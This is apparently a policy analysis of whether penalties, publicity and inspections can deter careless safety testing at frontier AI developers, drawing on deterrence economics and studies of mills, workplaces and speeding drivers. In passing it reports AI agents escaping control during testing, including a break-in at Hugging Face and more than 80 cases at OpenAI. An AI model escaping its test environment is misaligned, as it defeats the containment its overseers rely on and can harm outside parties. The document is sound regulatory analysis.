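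The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and the number of violations here could be enormous. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers worldwide. If each customer counted as one violation, at $2,500 each, the total would be $250 billion. It is hard to imagine a court awarding this, partly because most of those customers probably live outside California. But a developer's lawyers can't rule out a penalty in the billions, and that uncertainty may worry them more than a fixed fine of $1 million.

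The state wants OpenAI to surrender profits, but these may be hard to find. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to a report cited by PYMNTS. A court might still identify gains from a particular product.

### Why a larger fine is not a complete answer

Becker's model gives legislators a reason to raise F when penalties are rare. If offenders care only about the expected punishment, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves their behaviour unchanged and saves money on police and courts. Becker concludes that the cheapest policy would bring the chance of conviction arbitrarily close to zero and raise the fine to match. For people who dislike risk, a rare and heavy fine would deter even more than a likely and light one. Only people who like risk respond more to certainty than to severity, and Becker infers that offenders must like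 risk if, as experienced judges say, certainty deters them more.

Even if a developer's directors dislike risk in ordinary matters, the company can favour risk when the stakes are very large, because it keeps all the gains if it succeeds and cannot lose more than it owns if it fails.

This last point is the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's analysis, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since they can't pay the rest. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. If a developer can't pay the full penalty F, the amount it can pay replaces F in the condition.

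How soon a developer reaches this limit depends on the kind of incident. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could easily pay a penalty of $2.25 billion. Now suppose that a $50 million precaution lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand, and that half of catastrophes lead to a sanction. To make the precaution worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion if immediate, or, if imposed after two years, $144 billion at a 20% discount rate and $225 billion at 50%. The last two amounts exceed what the company holds. So for the rarest and worst failures, raising the fine eventually adds no further incentive.

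Cash is an imperfect measure of this limit. A company that investors value at over a trillion dollars could sell shares to pay a fine, unless the catastrophe had also destroyed that value. It would also have other creditors. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that it will owe many of these payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. The limit depends on what the company still has when the penalty arrives, and a company losing billions every quarter could have much less by then than it had at the time of the incident.

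Insurance may not solve the problem. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, cited in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Companies also have a weak motive to insure against losses they could never have paid, because part of the premium protects victims rather than the company.

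The law could require companies to buy liability insurance, or admit only those with some minimum of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds drawbacks in both. Either rule may shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate, and compulsory insurance improves care only when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. If it can't, the insured company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. This is a serious worry in AI, where precautions include how engineers run individual tests. Shavell's other remedies are extending liability to people or companies with some control over the company that causes the harm, criminal penalties, and direct safety regulation. Safety regulation works even if the company couldn't pay for a disaster, but how well it works depends on the rules the regulator writes.

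A larger fine (F) may also reduce the chance that a court will impose it (s). Becker suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. If tripling a fine from $1 billion to $3 billion halves that chance, the expected fine rises by only 50%. If the chance falls by more than two-thirds, the $3 billion fine deters less than the $1 billion fine. Courts may have good reasons to hesitate, since a penalty large enough to make up for every uncaught incident would look grossly unfair when applied to the one company that was caught.

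Governments have financial reasons to avoid severe penalties. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that budget projections suggest this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The attorney general still sued, so the state is willing to confront a company it depends on. It is much less certain that the state would impose a penalty large enough to ruin such a company, and developers can guess that it might not.

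The condition treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but individual managers may not stay to face the consequences. If one manager in five leaves each year, only 64% of those who chose to skip a precaution will still be there after two years, and about a third after five. A manager who is promoted for finishing a model on time gets that reward within months. Unless the company ties the later penalty to that manager, the manager's own F may be close to zero even when the company's is in the billions.

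The $50 million in the example is probably too low when a precaution slows the developer down. At OpenAI's run rate, a month's revenue is about $4.2 billion. If isolating the test environment delayed a model by a month, and the delay cost the company even a tenth of that, c would rise by about $420 million. To outweigh that increase alone, the penalty would have to be $8.3 billion if imposed immediately, and between $12 billion and $19 billion if imposed after two years.

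The prize for being first may be larger still. Anthropic's sales in April to June 2026 were $11.6 billion, two and a half times its sales in the whole of 2025, according to CNA. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A developer that believes this has little reason to fear any fine, because it could afford to pay if it won the race and might have nothing left to take if it lost. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on severe penalties, because raising the fine doesn't answer it.

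### What else a developer stands to lose

The analysis so far treats F as an official penalty. Defenders of an incident-based regime can reply that a developer fears the fine less than the lost business, lower valuation, private lawsuits and personal liability that come on top of it.

Commercial losses are the easiest to add to the condition. Let K be the business that a developer loses when an incident becomes public, and k the chance that it does. If the loss follows within weeks, it hardly needs discounting:

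c < q × [ s × F / (1 + r)^T + k × K ]

Even without a fine, if q is still 0.10 and the chance of publicity is 90%, a loss of about $560 million from that publicity would be enough to justify the $50 million precaution. That loss is little more than 1% of OpenAI's yearly run rate.

Losing a single customer could cost that much. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reports. On average, each was worth about $1.7 billion in that period. If a customer of that size left because of an incident, the company would lose more than the $1.44 billion penalty in the example, without the two-year delay.

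Customers may not leave after an incident. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and OpenAI's revenue for July to September was nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter. Its run rate then stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes. Nobody can tell from these totals how much OpenAI would have earned without the incident, because it was also cutting prices and releasing new models. But they don't show the sort of immediate loss that would replace a fine.

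Customers also need a safer developer to switch to. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. If business customers believe him, they have little reason to switch after one company's incident, and K may be small for every lab.

Investors could react faster than customers. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times, so a fall of 0.1% would cost its owners $1.25 billion. The company has put off its stock market listing until 2027, so for now this pressure works mainly through private negotiations with investors. Once a developer is listed, investors can respond to an incident on the same day. Adding the whole fall in share price to the other losses would double-count some of them, because much of the fall reflects the fines, lawsuits and lost sales that investors expect.

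Private lawsuits can lead to damages far above the statutory ceilings, but they are slow and usually require a victim with provable losses. The judgment-proof problem also applies, since a company that cannot pay a fine cannot pay damages either.

Personal liability is the only addition that could address both limited assets and managers who leave. Shavell notes that the fear of prison may deter people who would take the risk if only their assets were at stake, but that criminal penalties are costly for society to impose. A prosecutor can also charge a manager who left the company years earlier. But the three state acts penalise large developers as companies, so a personal threat would have to come from other laws. Managers would also discount that threat because of the same uncertain steps between the incident and the verdict.

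## Do rare or delayed penalties work on people?

In Becker's model, a regulator can make up for catching few offenders by fining them more heavily. That works only if people know roughly how likely a penalty is and weigh that chance properly. Laboratory experiments suggest that people often give rare penalties too little weight, at least when they learn about enforcement by breaking rules and seeing what happens. It is much less clear whether delaying a penalty weakens its effect.

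### Learning from what usually happens

People can learn about a risk by reading the odds, or by taking the risk repeatedly and seeing what happens. Psychologists call choices based on such experience "decisions from experience". People who decide this way tend to underweight rare events, acting as if an unlikely outcome were even less likely than it is.

*Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram et al., 2010) cites an experiment by Barron and Erev in which people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people preferred the gamble, even though it loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). Other work the paper cites found that this tendency grows as the punishment becomes less likely.

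A probable reason is that people judge an option by recalling a few of the times they chose it, and so small a sample usually doesn't include a rare outcome. Suppose someone recalls five past violations, and the regulator always sets the fine so that a violation costs $100 on average.

| Chance of a fine per violation | Size of the fine | Chance that none of the five recalled violations led to a fine |
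|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | 90% |
| 10% | $1,000 | 59% |
| 25% | $400 | 24% |
| 50% | $200 | 3% |

An offender who cares only about the average outcome would treat all four policies alike. Someone who relies on five memories would usually recall no fine under the first policy and would almost always recall one under the last. In the invented example, the careless test also had about a 2% chance of leading to a sanction.

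Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, tested whether rare penalties deter people as well as frequent ones in four studies with 816 students and online participants. Participants could repeatedly earn more money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked their answers. Then the experimenters announced that they would check a random sample and fine participants for each false answer they found. One group faced frequent checks and small fines, and another faced rare checks and large fines, with the same expected fine for both.

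Frequent small fines reduced cheating more than rare large ones. The advantage was greater among people who had cheated more when nobody was checking, who are the people a regulator would most want to influence. It also grew as checks became rarer, and it disappeared when they were moderately common. The last result fits the table, because if half of violations lead to a fine, a person who recalls five violations will nearly always recall a fine. In this study, then, small fines did better only where the alternative was a fine that hardly anyone experienced.

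*On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), an account of the research from supporters of the Technion, Teodorescu's university in Israel, describes a version in which the experimenters announced the size of the fine but not how often they would check. Frequent checks with small fines still worked better than rare checks with large ones. A frontier developer is in a similar position, since it knows the maximum fine but not how often a state will seek it.

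According to the same account, when enforcement reached fewer than 10% of violations, raising its frequency by a few percentage points drastically reduced violations. If that holds for companies, a regulator that now catches one careless developer in fifty could prevent many violations even if it still missed most of them. The account also found that a heavy punishment loses its effect because people react to the threat at first, but their fear wears off as they keep breaking the rule without being fined. This makes it less likely that one severe penalty could discipline the AI industry for years.

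### Punishing the first offenders

A regulator that can't punish every violation can still decide which ones to punish. Suppose that N companies could break a rule and the regulator has the staff to punish M of them. Obeying costs each company C, and the fine is F. If the regulator picks its targets at random and everybody breaks the rule, each company faces a chance of M/N of being fined. Erev and colleagues show that rational people are then sure to obey only if

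F ≥ C × N / M

With five companies and enough staff for one case, the fine has to be at least five times the cost of obeying to deter them reliably. If the fine is lower than that but still more than the cost of obeying, two outcomes are stable. Everyone may obey because the regulator would certainly punish a lone offender, or everyone may break the rule because the regulator cannot punish them all and each company's risk is small. OpenAI has said that every major lab has the same problem with its agents. If that is true, the industry is close to the second outcome.

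The regulator can solve this problem by committing to punish the first M offenders. If the companies decide one after another and can see what the others have done, a fine slightly above C is enough to keep any of them from offending first. Erev and colleagues call this "gentle continuous punishment".

Real people are less rational and know less, so an experiment tested the idea on 80 students in groups of four. In each of 200 rounds, a student pressed one of two unmarked buttons. The safe button always paid 1 point. The risky button, which counted as a violation, paid 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. In some groups, the computer punished one violator at random in each round. If all four students pressed the risky button, they averaged 2.25 points, more than twice what the safe button paid. In the other groups, the computer punished each of the first 200 violations.

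Students chose the risky button 67% of the time when the computer spread its punishments out and 8% of the time when it punished early violations without exception. The strict policy also needed fewer punishments, about 56 per group compared with more than 190. The students learned from their payoffs. Nobody had told them there was a rule, so guilt and respect for authority cannot explain the difference.

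Concentrating punishments early fails if the regulator detects few violations. Erev and colleagues simulated learners who judge each option mainly by a small sample of past rounds, and raised the fine as detection became less likely so that the expected fine stayed the same. The learners broke the rule 11% of the time when the regulator detected 90% of violations, 29% at 30% detection, and 54% at 10% detection, even though the fine was then nine times as large as at 90%. When punishments were spread out instead, learners broke the rule 60% of the time at 10% detection, so concentrating them early had lost nearly all its advantage.

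A regulator can easily meet this condition for publicly visible breaches, such as a missing safety framework, but probably not for a badly isolated test inside a company, unless someone inspects the company or an employee discloses it.

A field experiment on exam cheating suggests that preparing for severe punishments can get in the way of mild ones. The university had relied on the threat of heavy penalties, and at the start of each exam its proctors drew a seating map to support later cases. In seven courses, Erev and colleagues asked the proctors in one of the two exam rooms to draw the map 50 minutes later, which freed them to warn and move students early on. In every course, students in that room reported less cheating than students in the other room. Delaying the map required no extra staff or harsher penalties, though students' impressions are a weak measure of actual cheating.

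Severe penalties can also take longer to impose. Erev and colleagues point out that a university can impose a heavy punishment only after a long and costly process of review and appeal, while a proctor can give a warning on the spot. A $1 billion fine would also be slow, because any developer would fight it for years. The only quick penalty in the American AI laws, $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois, is for faulty paperwork rather than careless testing.

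### When people can read the odds

Rare penalties can deter cheating when people are told the odds. In *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, Henderson (2024) gave online workers a single chance to earn about 50 cents more by misreporting a coin flip, and told them how likely an audit was. With no audit, 23.8% cheated. The share fell to 15.5% with a 1% chance of a $1 fine, and to 10.5% with a 10% chance.

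The 1% chance of punishment lowered the expected gain from cheating by only one cent, so a person who calculated carefully would hardly have noticed it. With about 120 people in each group, the fall in cheating at 1% may be partly luck, but the evidence for the fall at 10% is much stronger. One explanation Henderson suggests is that the thought of punishment frightens people, and that this fear is not very sensitive to the odds.

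Henderson's results conflict less with those of Teodorescu and colleagues than they seem to, because his participants read the odds and chose once, whereas theirs chose repeatedly and learned how rarely they were fined. Teodorescu and colleagues note that earlier experiments with one described choice found severe punishments more effective. A new law may therefore frighten people most in its first months, before they have experienced how rarely the state enforces it.

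Lawmakers might hope that people will take a large fine as a sign of strict policing. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this with 675 participants in groups of three. One person in each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross. The others were responsible for the sanction and for monitoring, which had a 25% to 85% chance of detecting the taking. The potential taker saw the size of the sanction but had to guess the level of monitoring.

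When a participant had chosen the sanction deliberately, higher sanctions came with more monitoring, but the potential takers did not expect this. Their average guess was about the same at every level of sanction. About 34% expected more detection with higher sanctions, 33% expected less, and the rest expected no difference or gave guesses with no clear pattern. Higher sanctions still reduced taking, so severity had a direct effect on people who could see the sanction. On this evidence, New York's higher fine for repeated violations gives developers no particular reason to expect closer monitoring there than in California.

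The experiment also hints at how lawmakers might set fines. Participants who set only the sanction chose 435 points on average, compared with 578 when one person controlled both the sanction and the monitoring, though the difference is only weakly significant. Those who set only the sanction also seem to have overestimated how much monitoring would follow. American states divide the work similarly, with legislators setting the fines and attorneys general deciding whether to sue.

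Studies of drivers suggest that being penalised at all matters more than the size of the penalty. Goncalves and Mello (2022), in *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?*, used differences in how harshly police officers fine speeding drivers, and found that an extra $100 made a new speeding offence in the following year about 7% less likely. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, found that getting a ticket reduced repeat offences by 70%, while a higher fine added little. The ticket presumably matters so much more than the amount because it shows drivers that the cameras work and that the authority follows up.

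There is therefore good evidence that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity. Severity still has some effect, which is strongest when people know the penalty and have not yet learned how rarely it is imposed.

### Does it matter how soon the penalty comes?

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a punishment is more useful the sooner it follows the crime, because people then associate the two more strongly. In a survey reported in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), 48% of researchers who had published on crime said that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, but 35% knew of no evidence on the question and another 22% called the evidence scarce.

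*Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats* (Nagin and Pogarsky, 2001), an early test of whether faster punishment deters people more, surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of punishment predicted whether students said they would offend, but its speed did not. Severity had less influence on students who lived more for the present. Because the students were answering a survey, the results show how they thought about delay rather than how they reacted to a real one.

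*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with real money. Its 296 participants guessed which card the computer had drawn from a deck, and four times during the game they could cheat by looking at the card first. Cheating reduced a donation to charity. Each time someone cheated, there was a 25% chance of a fine worth $1 and suspension from a round. The experimenters varied how soon cheaters learned whether they had been caught, and how soon after that the penalty followed. The table gives the share of opportunities in which people cheated.

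| | Penalty straight after the verdict | Penalty two rounds after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate verdict** | 38.2% | 53.2% |
| **Verdict two rounds later** | 50.4% | 37.5% |

Delaying either the verdict or the penalty made cheating more common, but when both were delayed, cheating was no more common than with no delay. The usual economic theory, in which people give less weight to later penalties, predicts that cheating should rise steadily as the penalty moves further away. A theory in which people dread a coming punishment predicts that cheating should fall. Neither theory fits these results, and Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that a late penalty can still deter people if they are also left uncertain about whether they will get one.

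If that is right, a long investigation into a developer might itself be a deterrent. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because the comparisons involving a late verdict with a prompt penalty are only marginally significant, and a whole session took about 45 minutes, so the delays lasted only minutes. Among people who had cheated before, those the computer had just punished were more likely to cheat again, apparently to win back their losses. A developer that loses a month to a penalty could feel a similar pressure to hurry.

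The best field evidence comes from Říčany, a town near Prague. Its speed cameras record every passing car, including those within the limit, so Dušek and Traxler could follow the same cars before and after a ticket. When the system started in 2014, missing approvals and a backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months. The town later let the researchers randomize the order in which it sent tickets, so that some went out within four days and most of the others after two to four weeks. The typical fine was about $40.

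After a ticket arrived, the share of a car's trips above the speed limit fell by 44% in the backlog period and by 37% in the randomised one. The improvement lasted for the full 24 weeks the researchers tracked. They found no robust difference between the effects of prompt and late tickets. The experts they surveyed had expected one, predicting an average fall of 15.6 percentage points for a ticket sent within four days but only 6.6 points for one sent after four to eight weeks.

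Late tickets still allowed more speeding, because drivers kept speeding until the ticket came. AI developers may release many models while a case is pending, so for them, what happens during the delay matters more than whether the delay weakens their eventual response.

When the town took more than four weeks to send a ticket, drivers were also 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to pay on time. Dušek and Traxler think drivers took a late ticket as a sign that the authority was badly organised and might not chase them if they ignored it. Developers may draw the same conclusion about a regulator that takes years over its first case, and take its other demands less seriously.

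### The rise and fall of swift and certain probation

The best-known argument for swift penalties comes from a probation programme called Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE. Judge Steven Alm began it in 2004 for people who were likely to reoffend, many of them drug offenders. Anyone who failed a drug test or missed an appointment with a probation officer could expect to be jailed immediately every time, typically for several days. Courts elsewhere tend to overlook many such violations and then impose a long sentence.

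According to Buckenmaier and colleagues, an early evaluation of the pilot by Hawken and Kleiman found less drug use, crime and time in prison, and the government saved about $6,000 per participant per year. Many people took these results as proof that swift punishment works.

However, Dušek and Traxler point out that later trials of swift and certain punishment failed to reproduce the Hawaiian results. They also note that HOPE changed the certainty, speed and severity of punishment at once. Even if the pilot's success was entirely real, it could have come from catching nearly every violation rather than from punishing quickly. The later trials tested the same mixture, so their failure doesn't show that speed is useless. The programme may also be hard to copy without a judge as committed as Alm, because it needs judges, probation officers and jails to act promptly together.

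The same problem affects other studies of speed. Dušek and Traxler describe a Danish reform that shortened the wait between charges and prison for young offenders. Reoffending rose afterwards, but the reform also changed the ages at which offenders entered and left prison, and when they were free to commit crimes. In Italy, regions with slower courts have more crime. A Czech reform that sped up criminal cases had weak effects on burglary and embezzlement.

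*How legal awareness shapes developers' data compliance behavior*, a study of software developers, suggests that researchers also often leave celerity out because pressing for quick sanctions can conflict with fair procedure. So the effect of celerity by itself remains contested. Studies that isolate it cover delays of minutes in a laboratory and of up to about three months on the road, far shorter than the years a large corporate case can take.

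### How far do these results apply to AI companies?

Most of the people in these experiments risked a few dollars, decided alone and faced the same choice repeatedly. A frontier developer may risk millions or more and can ask lawyers about the law before it decides. Those lawyers are more like Henderson's participants, who read the odds, than the students pressing unmarked buttons. The lawyers may well give a rare penalty its full weight, or more, because a client will blame them for a fine they failed to mention.

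In the earlier example, a developer's weak isolation gives it a 10% yearly chance of a serious incident, and half of incidents lead to a sanction. A manager who oversees ten releases there, nine weeks apart, has an 83% chance of never seeing a serious incident and about a 92% chance of never seeing one that leads to a sanction. Each launch that goes well will look to engineers and managers like evidence that the weak isolation was safe.

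The effect of underweighting rare events therefore depends on who makes the decision. Lawyers check published safety frameworks, public statements about risk and reports to the authorities. The American AI laws mainly penalise developers for getting these wrong, and those penalties may work roughly as Becker's model predicts. But engineers with a deadline usually decide how well to isolate a test environment, and a lawyer may hear of it only after something has gone wrong. Even the duty to report relies on an engineer recognising an incident and telling the legal department.

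Companies can correct for poor memory in ways that individuals cannot. They can keep records of every failure, hire people to think about unlikely disasters, and refuse a launch until those people agree. But a company has to give such people real power, and it will be tempted to withhold it if their warnings have caused delays and nothing bad has happened.

Developers can also learn from one another. In the simulations by Erev and colleagues, learners who could see what happened to others responded even better to early punishment, as long as the regulator detected enough violations. The AI industry is small and its staff follow each other's news closely, so news of a single penalty would reach nearly everyone who needs to hear it. They will also notice when incidents bring no penalty. No court has yet ruled on any of the more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing.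 The engineers involved may be used to losing control of an agent and then carrying on with their work.

The speeding-ticket findings apply only partly to AI developers. For many drivers, the ticket was the first sign that anyone had noticed. A developer usually knows about its own incident long before a penalty arrives, so it can learn early whatever there is to learn from the incident itself. The nearest equivalent of the ticket is probably the first official demand rather than the final fine, because Dušek and Traxler measured the delay until the town sent the ticket, not until the driver paid. California's subpoena reached OpenAI in October, between ten and fifteen weeks after the company announced the Hugging Face break-in, a delay near the upper end of those in Říčany. But the ticket stated a fixed fine due within 15 days, while a subpoena only starts a dispute about whether the company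 owes anything.

People also avoid offending for reasons other than legal penalties. *What Deters Crime?*, a study of minor, non-violent offences in five countries, found that in each country people's own sense of wrongdoing deterred them more than legal sanctions did. Nagin and Pogarsky found that the non-legal consequences of a conviction deterred students at least as much as the legal ones. An engineer who believes that running a badly isolated test is wrong may refuse to do it, even if the fine is small. That motive is weaker if everyone in the team assumes that somebody else has checked the environment, or if nobody regards weak isolation as misconduct.

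None of these experiments tested a company, where lawyers and engineers push for different decisions. Regulators of mines, power stations and chemical plants have dealt with such companies for decades, and their records are a better guide to whether the lawyers or the engineers tend to prevail.

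## What have sanctions and disclosure done in other hazardous industries?

Factories, paper mills and mines respond to enforcement, sometimes within months, and a penalty against one company can make neighbouring companies more careful. The effect usually fades within a few years unless something renews it. Most of the evidence comes from industries where regulators can find many small violations before anyone is badly hurt, which they cannot yet do in frontier AI.

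### Inspections before anything goes wrong

Inspectors enforce process duties, so they can penalise a company for an unguarded machine before it injures anybody. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts do this work. It is hard to measure how many injuries they prevent, because injuries often prompt their inspections.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied workplace inspections that California had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. The US Department of Labor, in its review of the study, reports that injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment or the companies'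 survival.

The Department of Labor rates this evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to pick their comparison group from uninspected companies in the same industry and region. Inspectors may have passed over some of those companies after they came up in the draw.

The same team later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose workplaces for inspection from those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. The chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the effect of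 an inspection was nearer 4%, or 0.8 injuries.

This result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It may also understate the benefit, because OSHA inspected about a quarter of the other workplaces within three years anyway. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, which is cheap if the effect is real. A single inspection seems to make a workplace a little safer for a few years, but the effect is much smaller than the 2012 study suggested.

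### One mill's fine and its neighbours

Fines can have a larger effect because other companies hear about them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 American pulp and paper mills that had to report monthly how much organic waste and suspended solids they discharged into rivers. When a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in that state over the following year, and by about 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others.

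Shimshack and Ward argue that the mills responded because they were unsure how willing their regulator was to punish anyone. Few violations led to a sanction, and only eight of the 23 authorities in the study fined a mill for these pollutants at all, so a fine showed every mill in the state that the threat was real. Formal orders and notices of noncompliance issued without fines had no detectable effect. The size of a fine mattered much less than whether there was one, as it did for speeding drivers. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more.

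This is probably the best evidence for the view that one penalty can discipline an industry. But the mills' regulators already knew about most violations from the mills' own monthly reports, which showed that nearly half of the mills broke their limits at least once. Employees who falsified a report risked prison. Shimshack and Ward also checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they were underreporting at other times.

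A mill that broke its limit could therefore expect to be found out. The only doubt was whether the regulator would act, and a fine removed it. A fine against one AI developer would also show its rivals that a state is willing to punish, but each rival could still hope that a careless test would cause no incident, or that nobody would notice if it did. Mills also have more control than developers do over whether they break the rules. Shimshack and Ward treat violations as mostly the result of choices about production, maintenance and staffing, and true accidents as unusual. A developer chooses how well to isolate a model, but can't be sure whether the model will try to get out.

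In the earlier example of five careless developers, there is one penalty every four years on average. If a penalty's effect faded as quickly as it did among the mills, little of it would remain for about half of that time.

### Raising the penalty for repeat offenders

Regulators can make a fine more effective by increasing it each time a company reoffends. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates serious and repeat offenders against air pollution rules as "high priority violators", who face more inspections and higher fines until they fix the problem.

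*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this policy achieves. An earlier version of the paper describes a Texas oil refinery that had committed only minor violations until 2011, when somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open and a pipeline leaked benzene. The refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had another minor release, similar to those before the leak, but the regulator doubled the fine. After further releases, the refinery made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

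Blundell and colleagues used more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013 to model how plants decide when to make such investments. They estimated that, for a typical plant, being a high priority violator was as unwelcome as an extra fine of $10,900 every quarter. They also simulated a policy in which fines did not rise for the worst offenders. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep the damage at its original level, regulators would have had to impose 519% more in fines.

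These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the model correctly predicting how plants would behave under an untried policy. The logic is still persuasive, because plants can escape rising fines by investing, which gives the regulator most of the benefit of high fines without having to impose them often.

However, penalties can escalate only if a firm commits repeated violations. The refinery committed several in about two years, most of them minor. An AI developer with one reportable incident in ten years may never reach the higher fines that New York and Illinois set for repeat violations.

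Regulators who save enforcement for the worst offenders also risk preventing fewer violations. *Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018), a later paper on water pollution, found that an additional sanction prevents ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at companies that seldom offend as when they aim it at frequent offenders. The difference arises because regulators seldom have to carry out a threat against such companies, and so need few resources to keep it credible, rather than because these companies fear punishment more.

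### When the regulator names the company

In 2009, OSHA's national office decided to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. It did not announce this rule publicly. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory with penalties of $39,000 was probably much like one with penalties of $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to measure the effect of publicity separately from the effect of the fine.

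A press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. In a working-paper version, Johnson (2017) found that the improvement appeared immediately and lasted the full three years he examined. Over those three years, the surrounding workplaces also had about 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve.

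The 73% figure is uncertain because Johnson had to scale it up from a much smaller difference between workplaces near facilities on either side of the cutoff. OSHA did not follow its own rule consistently, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. He estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The working paper estimated 40 or more, but left out uninspected and more distant workplaces. Even if the lower number is right, publicity would save a lot of effort for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year.

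Companies seem to have worried more about how their workers would react than about the regulator. After a press release, other kinds of violation fell by at least as much as the kind it publicised, which suggests that managers weren't simply responding to a warning about what OSHA was looking for. Workplaces improved only in areas where labour unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid giving their workers grounds to demand better conditions or leave. Customers can matter too. Duke University, where Johnson works, reports that a flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its violations. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

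AI engineers are seldom in unions, but they are hard to replace and can easily move to a rival, which may give them power similar to that of unionized workers. They can use that power only if they know about incidents. The American AI laws keep incident reports confidential, so they lack the publicity that Johnson found so effective in OSHA's policy. Publicity about AI incidents therefore depends on journalists, outside researchers and the companies themselves.

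OSHA's press releases also described what inspectors had found, whether or not anyone had been hurt, so the agency could publicise a dangerous workplace in time to prevent an accident.

### What the evidence says as a whole

The mills and the press releases are among the most encouraging cases. The wider research gives much weaker evidence that punishing companies deters offending. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect offending by companies and their managers. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Some of the measures reviewed were associated with more offending.

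The less rigorous studies, such as those that did not control for other differences between companies, found stronger deterrence. Older studies did too, perhaps for the same reason. This suggests that some of the apparent benefit of punishment comes from poor research methods.

*What Works?*, a 2016 follow-up by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, combined results from 58 studies. Of the measures that regulators used alone, only "regulatory policy", a category that includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues see more promise in combining measures, as in "responsive regulation", where an agency starts with persuasion and moves to harsher penalties if a company does not cooperate.

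These averages are compatible with Shimshack and Ward's finding, because the reviews combine price-fixing, accounting fraud, pollution and unsafe workplaces, and a fine is likely to work better when violations are easy to see and the company can readily stop them. But the averages make it risky to assume that fines will work in a new industry because they worked on paper mills. A fine for missing an AI reporting deadline is more like the paper mill fines than a fine for a failure the developer did not foresee is.

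### Learning from a disaster, then forgetting it

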